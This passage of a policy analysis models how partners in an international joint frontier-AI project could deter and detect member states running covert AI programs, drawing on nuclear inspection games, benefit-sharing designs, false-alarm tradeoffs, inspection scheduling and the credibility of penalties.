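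The size of k for frontier AI is uncertain. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader gets about 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, which would suggest a very large effect. However, this figure comes from a model fitted to assumed catch-up times, and nobody has measured it directly.

Nuclear history offers some evidence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager cite several studies in which countries that received such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and eventually to acquire them. One of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program. Both findings are compatible with the model, because the aid can make a weapon easier to build while the treaty gives its members reasons not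 to build one. However, these are correlations, and a government that already wanted a bomb might have been especially keen to get civilian help.

Dennis and colleagues note that shared technology could also narrow the gap between a laggard and the leader, and so encourage the laggard to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. They therefore suggest that sharing agreements may need to include monitoring. In the model, partners who share know-how must raise D at the same time, or the sharing may do more harm than good.

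### Dividing the project among more members

A fixed prize deters less when more members divide it. With equal shares and the original numbers, the detection probability needed to deter a covert program is 0.46 for two members, 0.61 for five and 0.69 for ten. A larger group also has more countries to inspect, so a fixed inspection budget gives less detection per member.

Other things equal, members with smaller shares are harder to deter. If every founder in Forethought's draft faced the same costs and gains from cheating, deterring the United States, with its 52% of the equity, would require a detection probability of 0.45, while deterring a small founder with just under 2% would require 0.77. The real difference is probably smaller, because most of the small founders would have less chance of building a competitive system in secret, and therefore a lower g. A middle-sized member might be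 the hardest to deter if it had the capacity for a serious covert program but only a small stake in the joint one.

Adding members need not reduce the value of each member's share if they make the project more valuable. If ten members brought enough money, chips and researchers to raise V from 100 to 500, each would have a 10% share worth 50, and the needed detection probability would again be 0.46. Admitting a country that adds little would weaken deterrence for all the other members, unless it accepted a correspondingly small share.

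Knowledge, such as the research results that Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to share, is the other exception, because one member can use it without leaving less for the rest. If the shared discoveries are worth 50 to each member, the needed detection probability is 0.46 whether the consortium has two members or fifty. But discoveries are hard to take back. If the partners could withhold only a fifth of the discoveries' value, by denying a cheat later results, the needed probability would rise to 0.69, the same as for money divided among ten members. That figure doesn't include any help the discoveries might give to a covert program.

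### Whether a state would join at all

The sharing threshold applies to a state that is already a member. A state joins only if its share is worth at least as much to it as racing openly, or sV ≥ R, where R is the value of an open race to that state. The share must be worth a little more if the state has to pay for inspections.

A share large enough to persuade a state to join may be too small to deter it from cheating. A weak state with no hope of winning a race might gladly join for a 5% share and still run a covert program. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that use joint research and benefit sharing to attract signatories, especially states that are not at the forefront of AI. These benefits will discourage cheating only if the partners can detect it and withdraw the benefits in response.

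For a leading state, joining is the harder condition to meet. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about chips with built-in controls on their use, considers a treaty between two unequal rivals. A state would refuse to join if it was likely enough to win, valued victory highly enough and saw little danger of catastrophe. But the paper finds that joining could be worthwhile even for a state with an 80% chance of winning, under plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of catastrophe. If the leader remained reluctant, its rival could offer concessions.

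When racing risks disaster, a joint project can leave more to spend on inspections. Suppose victory is worth 100, and one state has an 80% chance of winning while the other has 20%. If racing is safe and costs nothing, they will demand shares of 80% and 20%, which leaves nothing to pay for inspections. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing is then worth 48 to the leader and 12 to the laggard. If a joint project avoids the catastrophe and is worth 100, the states can each take what racing was worth to them and have 40 left to divide or spend on inspections.

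With D = 0.5, the states could agree on 55% for the leader and 45% for the laggard. The leader gets more than the 48% it could expect from racing, and both shares are above the 40% needed for deterrence. The laggard would have joined for 12%, but the leader gives it far more to keep it from starting a covert program. With D = 0.4, each state would need 67.5%, so no division would deter both.

Even this may be too optimistic about the leader. It assumes that a caught member ends up with −P, but a powerful state might simply leave the project and race openly. Its payoff after detection would then be R, apart from the cost of the covert program, and the needed detection probability would be

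D ≥ (g − c)/(g + sV − R).

For a leader with half of the project and R = 48, this is 55/62, or 0.89. For a laggard with the same share and R = 12, it is 0.56. The leader is hard to deter because its share is worth barely more than what it could get by leaving.

The cost of verification can also use up the benefits of cooperation. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, before monitoring costs. Enough monitoring to deter a secret advance at the start of the pause costs each country about 0.86, more than half of that gain. Neither would agree to a system that cost more than 1.5, however well it worked.

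Partners can make both conditions easier to meet by lowering R. One proposal covered in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A state that stayed outside, or lost its certification for cheating, would then have a smaller market for its AI products.

Another approach is to make the winner of a race share its prize. In an example from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competing laboratories, racing raises the hurdle rate that a laboratory applies to safety to 8.3% a month. The contest for a reward that depends on speed accounts for 7.5 percentage points of this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the incentive to deploy early disappears if rivals split the rewards equally. It suggests a treaty version of the "windfall clause", a promise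 to give away part of any enormous profits from AI.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that firms might make this promise early because, while a windfall still looks unlikely, it commits little of their expected revenue. Governments might also find it easier to agree before they know who is ahead. But the government that won a secret race would have to honour the promise when its rivals were least able to enforce it. A windfall clause might therefore reassure a state that fears being left with nothing, while doing little to restrain one that intends to dominate the others.

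### Forms of sharing

A project can share money, ownership, services or knowledge with its members. Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. They focus mostly on spreading the benefits to poorer countries, but their account of how each form works also helps show which forms would deter a covert program.

| Form of sharing | What partners can withhold from a cheat | Help to a covert program |
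|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Payments not yet made | Limited, though money can buy chips and staff |
| Equity | Future dividends, and the holding itself if the agreement allows forfeiture | Limited, unless owners also get access to research |
| Model access | All future use | Moderate, since a strong model can assist research |
| Cloud computing time | All future use | Potentially high, but the provider can check for forbidden work |
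| Model weights | Later versions only | High |
| Know-how | Later discoveries only | High for a member with its own chips and researchers |

A member can spend revenue on whatever it values most, and Dennis and colleagues expect that recipients may prefer money to goods or services of equal value for this reason. But a government could also use the payments to fund its covert program. That probably matters little for a rich country, which can pay for the program anyway, but it could matter a great deal for a poor one.

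Equity ties a member's wealth to the joint project. If its covert program damaged the project's prospects, the member would lose money on its own stake even before anyone found out. This works only if the member cannot sell its stake before starting a secret program, so the agreement could bar members from selling their founding shares.

A member with model access usually sends requests to a system running on the project's own computers. Stafford and Trager mention this as a way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. The project can end the service immediately, but until then the member could use the model to write code or plan experiments for its covert program. The project would need to look for such requests, which might be difficult if the member also did permitted AI research.

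Computing time is similarly easy to withdraw if the machines stay in the project's data centres. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify workloads to verify that users are not training potentially dangerous models. Chips shipped to a member are much harder to recover, and the member could put them straight into a hidden data centre.

Releasing the weights gives away a finished system. Dennis and colleagues observe that once capabilities have spread widely in this way, it is practically impossible to restrict or recall them. In the numerical model, suppose a member receives half of the project's value as model access, the partners can withhold 90% of that value, and k = 30. The partners then need a detection probability of 0.54 to deter a covert program. If the member instead receives the same value as weights, the partners can withhold only 10% of it, and k = 80,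 they need a probability of 0.83, which is higher than the 0.79 needed if the member received nothing.

Know-how is almost as hard to take back, but its danger depends on who receives it. Dennis and colleagues point out that knowledge of training methods is of limited use without enough computing power, data and skilled staff. The project could therefore share its methods fairly safely with a member for as long as it had few advanced chips. A member with large lawful data centres might lack only this information for a covert program.

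The forms of sharing that are easiest to withdraw may be worth least to a government that joined to stop depending on others. Such a government might value model access only half as much as weights of the same nominal value. In the example, access would then require a detection probability of 0.65 instead of 0.54. Access would still deter better than weights, but the government might decide not to join because access is worth less to it. The partners could compensate it with more revenue or equity, or give it full control of narrow tools, such as systems for health care or farming, that would help little with a covert frontier program.

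## What detection probability means and how it is raised

Every threshold so far has taken the detection probability D as given. In practice, the partners have to achieve it before a covert program finishes, with a limited number of inspectors and with tests that are sometimes wrong.

### False alarms

Suppose inspectors use a data centre's electricity consumption to estimate how much computation it has done. If the estimate exceeds the declared amount, the operator may have hidden a training run, or the meter may be faulty. The inspectors can treat this as a hypothesis test with two possible errors. They can accuse a compliant member, with false-alarm probability α, or miss a guilty one, with probability 1 − D, where D is the detection probability.

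Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, explain that ordinary statistics is not enough here because a standard test is about a state of nature, such as whether a drug works, while in an inspection the inspectee decides whether there is anything to find. The handbook chapter by Avenhaus and colleagues treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspectee can manipulate the data. A government that knew how accurate the meters were could split a forbidden run into pieces small enough to pass for measurement error. So D has to be the chance of catching the method of cheating that a member would choose, which may be much lower than the chance of catching a careless method.

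False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish loyal members too. If a false alarm costs a compliant member its share and the penalty P, the member can expect (1 − α)sV − αP instead of sV. The payoff from cheating stays the same, so complying is at least as good when

(1 − α)sV − αP ≥ (1 − D)(sV + g) − DP − c,

which simplifies to

(D − α)(sV + P) + c ≥ (1 − D)g.

When false alarms are possible, punishment deters cheating only to the extent that a cheat is more likely to be punished than a loyal member. In the numerical example, a member with half of the project and D = 0.5 expects to lose 35 and gain 30 by cheating, so it complies. With a false-alarm probability of 10%, the expected loss falls to 29 and cheating becomes worthwhile. The sharing threshold rises from 40% to 52.5%.

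The partners could demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but they would then miss more violations. Avenhaus and Krieger note that as α approaches zero, the chance of missing a violation generally approaches one. The table shows this for a test in which cheating shifts the reading by 1.5 times the typical measurement error, a ratio from one of their illustrations. The member again holds half of the project.

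| False-alarm probability α | Detection probability D | Expected loss from cheating | Expected gain from cheating | Value of membership if loyal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 17 | 48 | 49 |
| 5% | 44% | 29 | 33 | 47 |
| 10% | 59% | 34 | 25 | 44 |
| 20% | 74% | 38 | 15 | 38 |

Medical and biological researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate by convention, often at 5%. That rate would be too low here, because the partners need to accept at least 6.4% to deter the member. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that safeguards inspectors cannot rely on convention, because a false alarm has serious consequences for both sides. In their model, the inspector does best to announce the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspectee complies. If the gain from cheating is large enough compared with the sanction, no such rate exists.

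A more accurate test avoids much of this dilemma. If the partners measured twice as accurately, cheating would shift the reading by three times the typical error, and they would catch 75% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

They can also investigate an alarm before punishing anyone. Rothenstein and Zamir assume that further investigation always establishes the truth, as do Avenhaus and Krieger. If a loyal member loses only 2 by being investigated, a 10% false-alarm rate barely matters. With D = 0.5, the expected loss from cheating is 34.8, still above the gain of 30. But a real investigation might clear a guilty member. If it wrongly cleared one cheat in ten, D would fall to 0.45, and the member would again do slightly better by cheating.

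An alarm can also reveal the inspectors' plans. Rothenstein and Zamir study a single inspection that the inspectee doesn't notice unless it raises an alarm. After a false alarm, the inspectee knows the inspector has used up the inspection, so its best response is to violate immediately. Partners who have just cleared a member should therefore keep the ability to inspect it again.

### The time available for detection

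The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims for "timely detection" of diverted nuclear material and for deterrence through the risk of "early detection". Avenhaus and Krieger treat these as different goals. Timely detection means finding a violation before a critical moment, while early detection means finding it as soon as possible.

For nuclear material, the critical moment depends on how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's estimates range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. For an AI program, the critical moment may come when training ends. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) writes that partners receive "information, not a warning" if they discover a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied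 the model.

A simple formula shows how much the available time matters. Suppose the partners find covert programs at a constant rate h per year, however long a program has been running. The chance that a program is still hidden after T years is exp(−hT). If it needs T years to reach the point where nobody can stop it, then

D = 1 − exp(−hT).

The table uses a rate of 0.3, which gives the partners about a 26% chance of finding a program in its first year.

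| Time the program needs | Detection probability D | Sharing threshold | Rate h needed to deter a member with a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 59% | 23% | 0.20 |
| 2 years | 45% | 52% | 0.31 |
| 1 year | 26% | out of reach | 0.61 |
| 6 months | 14% | out of reach | 1.23 |

Faster AI progress therefore weakens deterrence even if the inspectors work as well as before. If a program that once took three years takes only one, the partners must detect it three times as quickly to keep D the same. This may be difficult, because better algorithms could also let the member use fewer chips, which would be easier to hide.

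The partners also need time to confirm what they have found and agree on a response. If that takes three months, they have to find the program at least three months before it finishes. This reduces D from 59% to 56% for a three-year program, and from 26% to 20% for a one-year program. Agreeing on the response in advance would help most against fast programs.

Independent ways of finding a program add to the rate. If a second source also finds programs at a rate of 0.3, D rises from 26% to 45% for a one-year program. The rates add like this only if the sources fail for different reasons. A government that has disguised a building from one satellite has probably disguised it from another.

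The constant rate is a simplification. A program might be easiest to notice during construction and much harder to notice once the machines are running, in which case partners who missed the construction would be unlikely to find it later. Determining how long real programs stayed hidden requires historical evidence.

The formula suits a program that benefits a government only when complete. A government might instead gain from every month in which it secretly leads its partners. For such cases, Avenhaus and Krieger assume that the gain is proportional to the time until detection, and that the inspectee complies if the sanction outweighs the gain it expects before detection.

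One of their examples covers a year with a thorough inspection at the end and one extra inspection after three, six or nine months. The inspector should choose these dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. An inspectee that times its violation as well as possible then goes undetected for five and a half months on average. If the extra inspection misses half of all violations, the average rises to eight months, so the sanction has to be about 45% larger to deter the inspectee.

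A few thorough inspections can shorten the delay before detection with less work than frequent brief ones. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store with 100 sealed casks of spent nuclear fuel, where a thief would have to break at least one seal. To keep the expected delay to six months, inspectors can visit once during the year and check 84 seals, visit twice and check 50 each time, or visit three times and check 46 each time. The single visit requires the fewest checks and the least travel, but it takes seven hours at five minutes a seal. Partners inspecting data centres would face a similar choice between a few thorough visits and many quick ones.

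### Repeated inspections

A member that can count visits may know when it is safe to cheat. Dresher's game shows how an inspector with fewer inspections than periods should respond. The inspectee may commit one violation, and the inspector catches it only by inspecting in the same period. This assumption suits a forbidden training run in a lawful data centre, if the operator can erase the evidence afterwards. It suits a hidden data centre less well, because a later inspection could still find the building.

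One example is an inspection game with three periods and one inspection, where the violator gains 1 from an undetected violation and the penalty is also 1. Von Stengel solves such games recursively, starting near the end and working backwards.

If the inspector still has its inspection in the last period, it will certainly use it, so the inspectee complies and gets 0. Suppose that with two periods left, the inspector inspects now with probability p. An inspectee that cheats now gets 1 if there is no inspection and −1 if there is, or 1 − 2p on average. If it waits, it gets p on average, because an inspection now would leave it free to cheat in the last period. At p = 1/3, both choices are worth 1/3 to the inspectee.

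In the first of the three periods, cheating is again worth 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth 1 if the inspector uses its inspection, and otherwise leads to the two-period game worth 1/3, so its expected value is p + (1 − p)/3. Cheating and waiting are worth the same when p = 1/4. At the start of the game, the chance that the inspection happens in the first period is 1/4, in the second 1/4 (3/4 × 1/3), and in the third 1/2.

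The inspector tends to wait because, after an early inspection, the inspectee knows it can cheat without being caught. With no penalty, the inspector would be equally likely to inspect in any of the three periods. With a penalty of 9 instead of 1, it would save its inspection for the last period five times out of six, and the value of the game to the inspectee would fall from 1/2 to 1/6.

The inspector can choose its best plan without knowing whether it has already missed a violation. Von Stengel proves that this plan depends only on the penalty and on how many periods and inspections remain, even if the inspectee can violate several times for different rewards. He assumes that the penalty at each step is proportional to the reward. Partners in an AI project could therefore follow such a plan without guessing how far a hidden program had progressed.

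A violation that takes longer gives the inspector more chances to detect it, just as a longer program does in the hazard formula. Suppose the inspectee must evade detection in two of the three periods before it earns anything, like a thief who needs two thefts to get enough material for a bomb. Von Stengel's formula then gives the inspectee 1/4, compared with 1/2 when one undetected period is enough.

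Even an inspector that commits to its plan in advance cannot deter a member after using up a fixed number of visits. With one inspection in three periods, the inspector has a 1/2 chance of using it before the last period, so the member cheats half the time. The partners can avoid this by holding a separate public draw in every period, using the method described earlier.

| Inspection plan over three periods | Average number of visits | Chance that the member cheats |
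|---|---|---|
| Exactly one visit | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Exactly two visits | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| A separate 50% draw in each period | 1.5 | 0 |

The random draw needs fewer visits on average than the two-visit plan to deter the member, because a visit in one period never makes the next period safe for a violation. But the partners must accept an unpredictable budget. One time in eight, the draw will require inspections in all three periods, and the inspectorate must have the staff to carry them out.

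Counting visits is more useful to a cheating inspectee when inspections can miss violations. Avenhaus and Krieger compare inspectees that fix their plans at the start with ones that adapt as they observe visits. In their example, with three possible dates and two extra inspections, adapting delays detection only if inspections miss some violations but fewer than half. They suggest that this advantage arises because, after an inspection that finds nothing, only the inspectee knows whether there was a violation to find.

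### Dividing inspectors among members

An inspectorate that watches several members has to decide how much effort to devote to each. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a controversy over this at the IAEA. For a single state, choosing a required detection probability amounts to assuming something about the state's gains and losses. But when several states have different incentives, no single technical target can replace those judgements. Some IAEA administrators looked for one anyway, and the statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem".

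*Equal treatment* can leave a joint project exposed. Suppose three members hold shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The first two would gain 60 from a covert program, as before, while the third has less capacity and would gain only 20. The cost of a program is still 5 and the penalty 10. One unit of inspection effort adds 1 to hT, so D = 1 − exp(−effort).

| Member | Share | Covert gain | D needed | Effort needed |
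|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| B | 30% | 60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| C | 20% | 20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The partners can deter all three with a total effort of about 1.77. If they divided that effort equally, D would be about 0.45 for each, which is more than enough for C, slightly too low for A and far too low for B. B needs the most effort because it combines a large covert gain with a modest share.

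If a small budget cut left the partners with only 1.5 units and they reduced inspections of every member in proportion, all three members would fall below their thresholds and none would be deterred. Concentrating inspections on A and B would still deter those two, but C could then cheat with little risk. The better choice depends on how dangerous a program in C would be.

*Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) treats this problem as a game with many players, mainly in the context of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It looks for the conditions under which inspections deter every state, in keeping with the treaty's original emphasis on objectivity. Members of an AI project would probably care about objectivity too. B might resent facing more inspectors than A, especially since B has the smaller share. Giving B a larger share would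 reduce the inspections it needs, which could avoid some of this resentment.

### Dividing inspectors among routes

A state can usually break an agreement in several ways. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) describes the IAEA's move towards planning safeguards around the state as a whole, using all relevant information to focus on the greatest risks. This includes acquisition path analysis, which examines the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon.

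The formal method first maps these routes as a network, in which the points are forms of nuclear material and the arrows are the steps that turn one form into the next. A step might be diverting material from a declared plant, misusing that plant or operating a secret one. Analysts rate each step by how attractive it would be to the state, and a computer then lists every complete route to a weapon. Finally, analysts model the state's choice of route and the inspectorate's choice of where to look as a game. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2016) combines networks and games in this way. The ratings are a weakness of the method because estimates of how long a route would take are uncertain and open to bias.

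The IAEA is still developing the approach. In *PATHFINDER*, Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026) present a software tool for acquisition path analysis built by staff of the agency and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

A similar analysis of an AI project might compare a forbidden run in a lawful data centre with one in a hidden data centre. Suppose a member with half of the project would gain 60 from either run, but the lawful site costs 5 and the hidden site costs 20. To deter the member, the partners then need a detection probability of 0.46 at the lawful site and only 0.33 at the hidden one. However, if each unit of effort is only a quarter as effective at finding hidden sites, they need 0.61 units of effort for the lawful site and 1.62 for the hidden one. The hidden site therefore takes almost three-quarters of the total effort, even though it needs a lower detection probability.

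The D in the sharing threshold is the detection probability for the member's best available route. An average over all routes could be badly misleading. If an inspectorate put all its effort into the lawful site, where its work produces clear results, it could report a detection probability of 89%, but the member would use a hidden site instead, for a net gain of 40 and no risk of detection.

Some effort on unlikely routes may therefore be worthwhile, even if inspectors never find anything there. For the same reason, a breakthrough in inspecting declared data centres might add little deterrence until the partners also get better at finding undeclared ones.

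### When inspections reveal too much

The partners could improve most of these numbers by inspecting more. But the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection poses a dilemma, which helps explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, states need enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the inspected state that the inspector could exploit in a later crisis or war. The dilemma is worst when inspectors must enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

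Daley gives the example of the test-ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided reassurance, but they would also have created opportunities for espionage. The two sides disagreed about other matters too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

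In the model, let x be the cost to a member of the secrets that inspections reveal. The member pays this cost whether it complies or cheats, so x drops out of the compliance condition. But it makes joining less attractive, because a state now joins only if

sV − x ≥ R,

where R is again the value of racing openly. In the earlier example, the leader's half of the project was worth 50 and racing was worth 48, so it would refuse any inspections that cost it more than 2. The laggard, for whom racing was worth only 12, would accept a cost of up to 38.

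The leader was also harder to deter, requiring a detection probability of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the laggard. Suppose exposure lowers the inspected party's payoff by 1 for each unit of inspection effort. Deterring the leader takes about 2.2 units of effort, slightly more than it would tolerate, while deterring the laggard takes only 0.8. No level of inspection would therefore deter the leader and still leave it willing to join. The partners would have to offer it a larger share, make racing less attractive or find a way to inspect that reveals less.

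Daley draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why some weapons are easier to inspect than others. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so other states can watch them from a distance. A fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector would have to see a lot of legitimate business to tell which. AI data centres fall in between. They are big and need a lot of power, but the same machines may serve companies, researchers, spies and soldiers. While checking the size of a training run, an inspector might also learn how quickly a state can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

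AI tools that detect forbidden training may help, but Daley warns that they could also extract secrets from seemingly harmless records, including old records that a rival has stored until its tools improve. A state that fears this will release less data, which leaves its partners less certain and more likely to demand further access. Daley proposes separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state verify what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government.

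A jointly governed secretariat could also limit what each state reveals to the other. In Daley's hypothetical US–China agreement, the secretariat would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with other evidence, and request access to a site only when something looked wrong. Neither state's intelligence service would receive the other's raw data directly, but both governments would still have to trust the secretariat's staff.

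### Working side by side

A joint project could ease the dilemma in ways that an ordinary arms treaty cannot. If the members' researchers build the frontier systems together, no member has to expose a private laboratory to prove what happens there. The more outside training the agreement bans, the less inspectors can disrupt legitimate frontier work. A large training run outside the project would then be suspicious in itself. This benefit would be small if the agreement let members keep large national programs.

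Colleagues on the joint project may also notice signs of a covert program that inspectors would miss. Such a program needs scarce specialists, so a member might have to withdraw some of its best people from the joint project or stop sending them. Those who work with them could notice sudden departures, unexplained absences or questions that don't fit the joint work. Because they would learn this without entering any secret site, the chance of detection would rise while the member revealed relatively little of its sensitive work.

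These advantages are plausible, but their size is unknown. A government could assign its less talented researchers to the joint project from the start, or recruit people for the covert program whom the partners had never met. The sites that states most want to protect, such as military and intelligence data centres, would still be outside the project. The partners would learn little about activity at those sites from friendly relations in the shared laboratory, so they would still need some form of inspection at the sites themselves.

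Working together also teaches members how to build frontier systems. Suppose colleagues' suspicions raise the yearly rate at which the partners find covert programs from 0.3 to 0.5. For a three-year program, D rises from 59% to 78%. But if a member's researchers bring home enough knowledge to finish in two years, D is only 63%. If the program takes less than 1.8 years, the partners are less likely to catch it in time than if the researchers had never worked together.

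## Which penalties can deter

Detecting a covert program in time deters nobody unless the partners then act on the discovery. In the numerical example, a caught member loses its share and suffers a further penalty, P, of 10. No court has authority over the members of a joint AI project, so the partners have to impose both losses themselves, which may hurt them too.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article on the proposed nuclear test ban, that a violator gains or loses according to the political and military consequences of being found out. Most of the debate at the time concerned how to detect violations. But even if detection is very likely, a government will not be deterred if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. Treaty partners should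 therefore study how a violator might escape punishment as carefully as they study how it might hide. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) sets out the argument and asks how well it had aged.

In the model, a program that the partners find but don't respond to is worth as much to its owner as one they never find. Deterrence therefore depends on D multiplied by the chance that the partners respond. A member with half of the project complies if that product is at least 0.46. An inspectorate that finds 90% of covert programs in time would fall just short of this if the partners responded to only half of its findings.

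Iklé had modest hopes for the response to a violation. His earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), considers four consequences of detection: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. He thought world opinion was weak because people soon forget. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. This is a problem for a joint AI project, since the government its partners fear most is probably the adventurous one, which hopes to win outright. Iklé also doubted that the injured country would keep up its sanctions, because doing so might put its other long-term plans at risk.

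Restoring the old situation is a poor deterrent because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". For an AI project, this penalty would be a return to open racing, which deterred the leader in the earlier example only if the probability of detection, D, was at least 0.89. If the partners instead pooled their money and chips to race harder than before, reducing the leader's expected payoff from a race from 48 to 20, D would need to be at least 0.61.

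Iklé argued that partners who want to deter cheating must show that they are ready to respond with a "double sacrifice", by spending more on defence and accepting the danger of fiercer military competition. With frontier AI, the second sacrifice could be the larger one. If racing makes an accident more likely, partners who race harder to punish a cheat also put themselves in greater danger.

### What the partners can take away

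Expulsion is the quickest penalty, since the partners can vote on it within days. The cheating member loses its say in how the joint systems are run, as well as its share in the project. The partners lose whatever that member contributed. This matters little if the member is small, but expelling one that hosts the main data centres could end the project. Expulsion also ends the inspectors' right of entry, so the partners may know less about the covert program afterwards than they did before.

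Losing future benefits adds to P only if those benefits come from outside the project, because the model already counts the cheat's share of the project. The partners might exclude the cheat from a successor project or from agreements on trade or defence, but they would lose their own gains from that cooperation. They can announce the exclusion at once, but the cheat would bear the loss over many years, so a government that expects to win the race within two years may hardly care.

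Economic sanctions take longer to arrange. Exporters and consumers in the sanctioning countries pay part of the cost, and the country that trades most with the cheat pays the most, which gives it a reason to hold out for something milder. A country could finish a one-year program before the members agreed on a list of banned goods. Roberts is more hopeful about sanctions than Iklé was, because governments had since learned to impose them jointly and to aim them at particular companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a trade penalty, a ban on sales of certain chemicals to states that stay outside the treaty. An AI agreement could do the same with advanced chips and cloud services, so the partners would not have to negotiate a ban during a crisis.

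A chip embargo targets the program more directly, and it requires relatively few governments to cooperate because a handful of companies control the supply of the most advanced chips. The chip makers and their home countries bear most of the cost in lost sales. However, a covert program would probably have acquired its chips before anyone discovered it, so an embargo would mainly prevent the owner from replacing or adding to them. An embargo would also do little to a member that could make its own chips, and it would give every other member a reason to learn how.

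The partners could also resume open racing, though this would leave everyone worse off. If they had closed their national laboratories when they joined, they would need months or years to rebuild them, while the cheat already had a working program. The ban on national laboratories makes a covert program easier to spot, but it also weakens the threat to resume racing. An attack on the hidden data centre would be faster than any of these measures, but few governments would believe a threat to bomb a nuclear power.

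Several members usually have to agree on a penalty, and they may not all feel threatened. Roberts notes that states are reluctant to help enforce a treaty when a violation doesn't endanger them. Some also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the violator. A covert frontier program might alarm everyone, which would make agreement easier, but a close ally of the cheat could still expect to be safe. A cheat can also exploit doubts about the evidence. According to a commentary on covert aggression published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, law-abiding governments hesitate to accuse a rival without proof, and their rivals create just enough confusion to delay the accusation. If a program needs only a year, a few months of argument may be enough to protect it.

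### When the program finishes first

The model multiplies P by D, so no penalty deters unless the partners have some chance of imposing it. In the model, a large enough penalty makes up for a small chance, but if D were only 10%, deterring a member with half of the project would take a penalty of 440, more than four times the value of the entire project. Nothing short of war seems likely to do that much damage to a large state.

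The penalty may also shrink as the program advances. A government whose hidden system already writes software, designs chips or conducts cyberattacks better than its partners' systems is harder to sanction than one that has just started building a data centre. Suppose the penalty is worth 40 at the start of a two-year program and falls steadily to zero by the end. If the partners find programs at a rate of 0.3 a year, the average penalty for programs found before completion is about 22.

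In the extreme case, the program succeeds before anyone finds it and gives the government running it such an advantage that nobody can punish it afterwards. That government could ignore an expulsion, replace lost trade and deter an attack. Only the chance of earlier detection, and any value the government places on the joint project that the program's success would destroy, can then deter it.

Success may not bring so much power, however. A government that had gained a lead of a few months would still need foreign markets and perhaps foreign chips. If half of all successful programs were later discovered and their owners received a penalty of 40 each, the expected gain from success would fall from 60 to 40. For a member that has half of the project and also faces a penalty of 40 if caught in time, the detection probability needed to deter it would fall from 0.37 to 0.27. It is therefore worth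 continuing to look for programs that may already have finished, although this would not deter a government that is sure it will win outright.

### Threats that the partners may not carry out

A government considering a covert program will discount a penalty it doubts will be imposed. A penalty of 40 with a 25% chance of being imposed deters as much as a guaranteed penalty of 10 (0.25 × 40). For a member with half of the project, a guaranteed penalty of 40 would reduce the detection probability needed for deterrence to 0.37, but a 25% chance of that penalty would leave it at 0.46.

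This calculation assumes that governments are indifferent to risk. A government that feared ruin might give the 25% chance more weight, and an overconfident one might ignore it. Raising the penalty may not help, because harsher measures usually hurt the partners more, which makes the threat to impose them less believable. If a penalty of 100 had only a 10% chance of being imposed, the expected penalty would again be 10.

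A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the one who makes it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives the example of pedestrians who stop trucks on a busy street by stepping in front of them against the lights. The pedestrian would suffer far more than the driver in a collision, but the driver stops if he believes the pedestrian will not jump back. Partners in a shared AI project have a harder time convincing a potential cheat that they will punish it, because they decide whether to do so only after the cheating has happened. By then, punishment can no longer prevent the violation, although it may discourage the next one.

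At that point both sides may prefer to renegotiate, replacing the agreed penalty with terms that suit them better. In the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, suppose the laggard discovers the leader's covert program. If it ends the project as threatened, it gets 12 from an open race. If it forgives the leader and the leader then complies, it keeps its share, worth 45. Even if a second betrayal would leave it with nothing, the laggard does better to forgive whenever it thinks the leader is more than 27% likely to comply.

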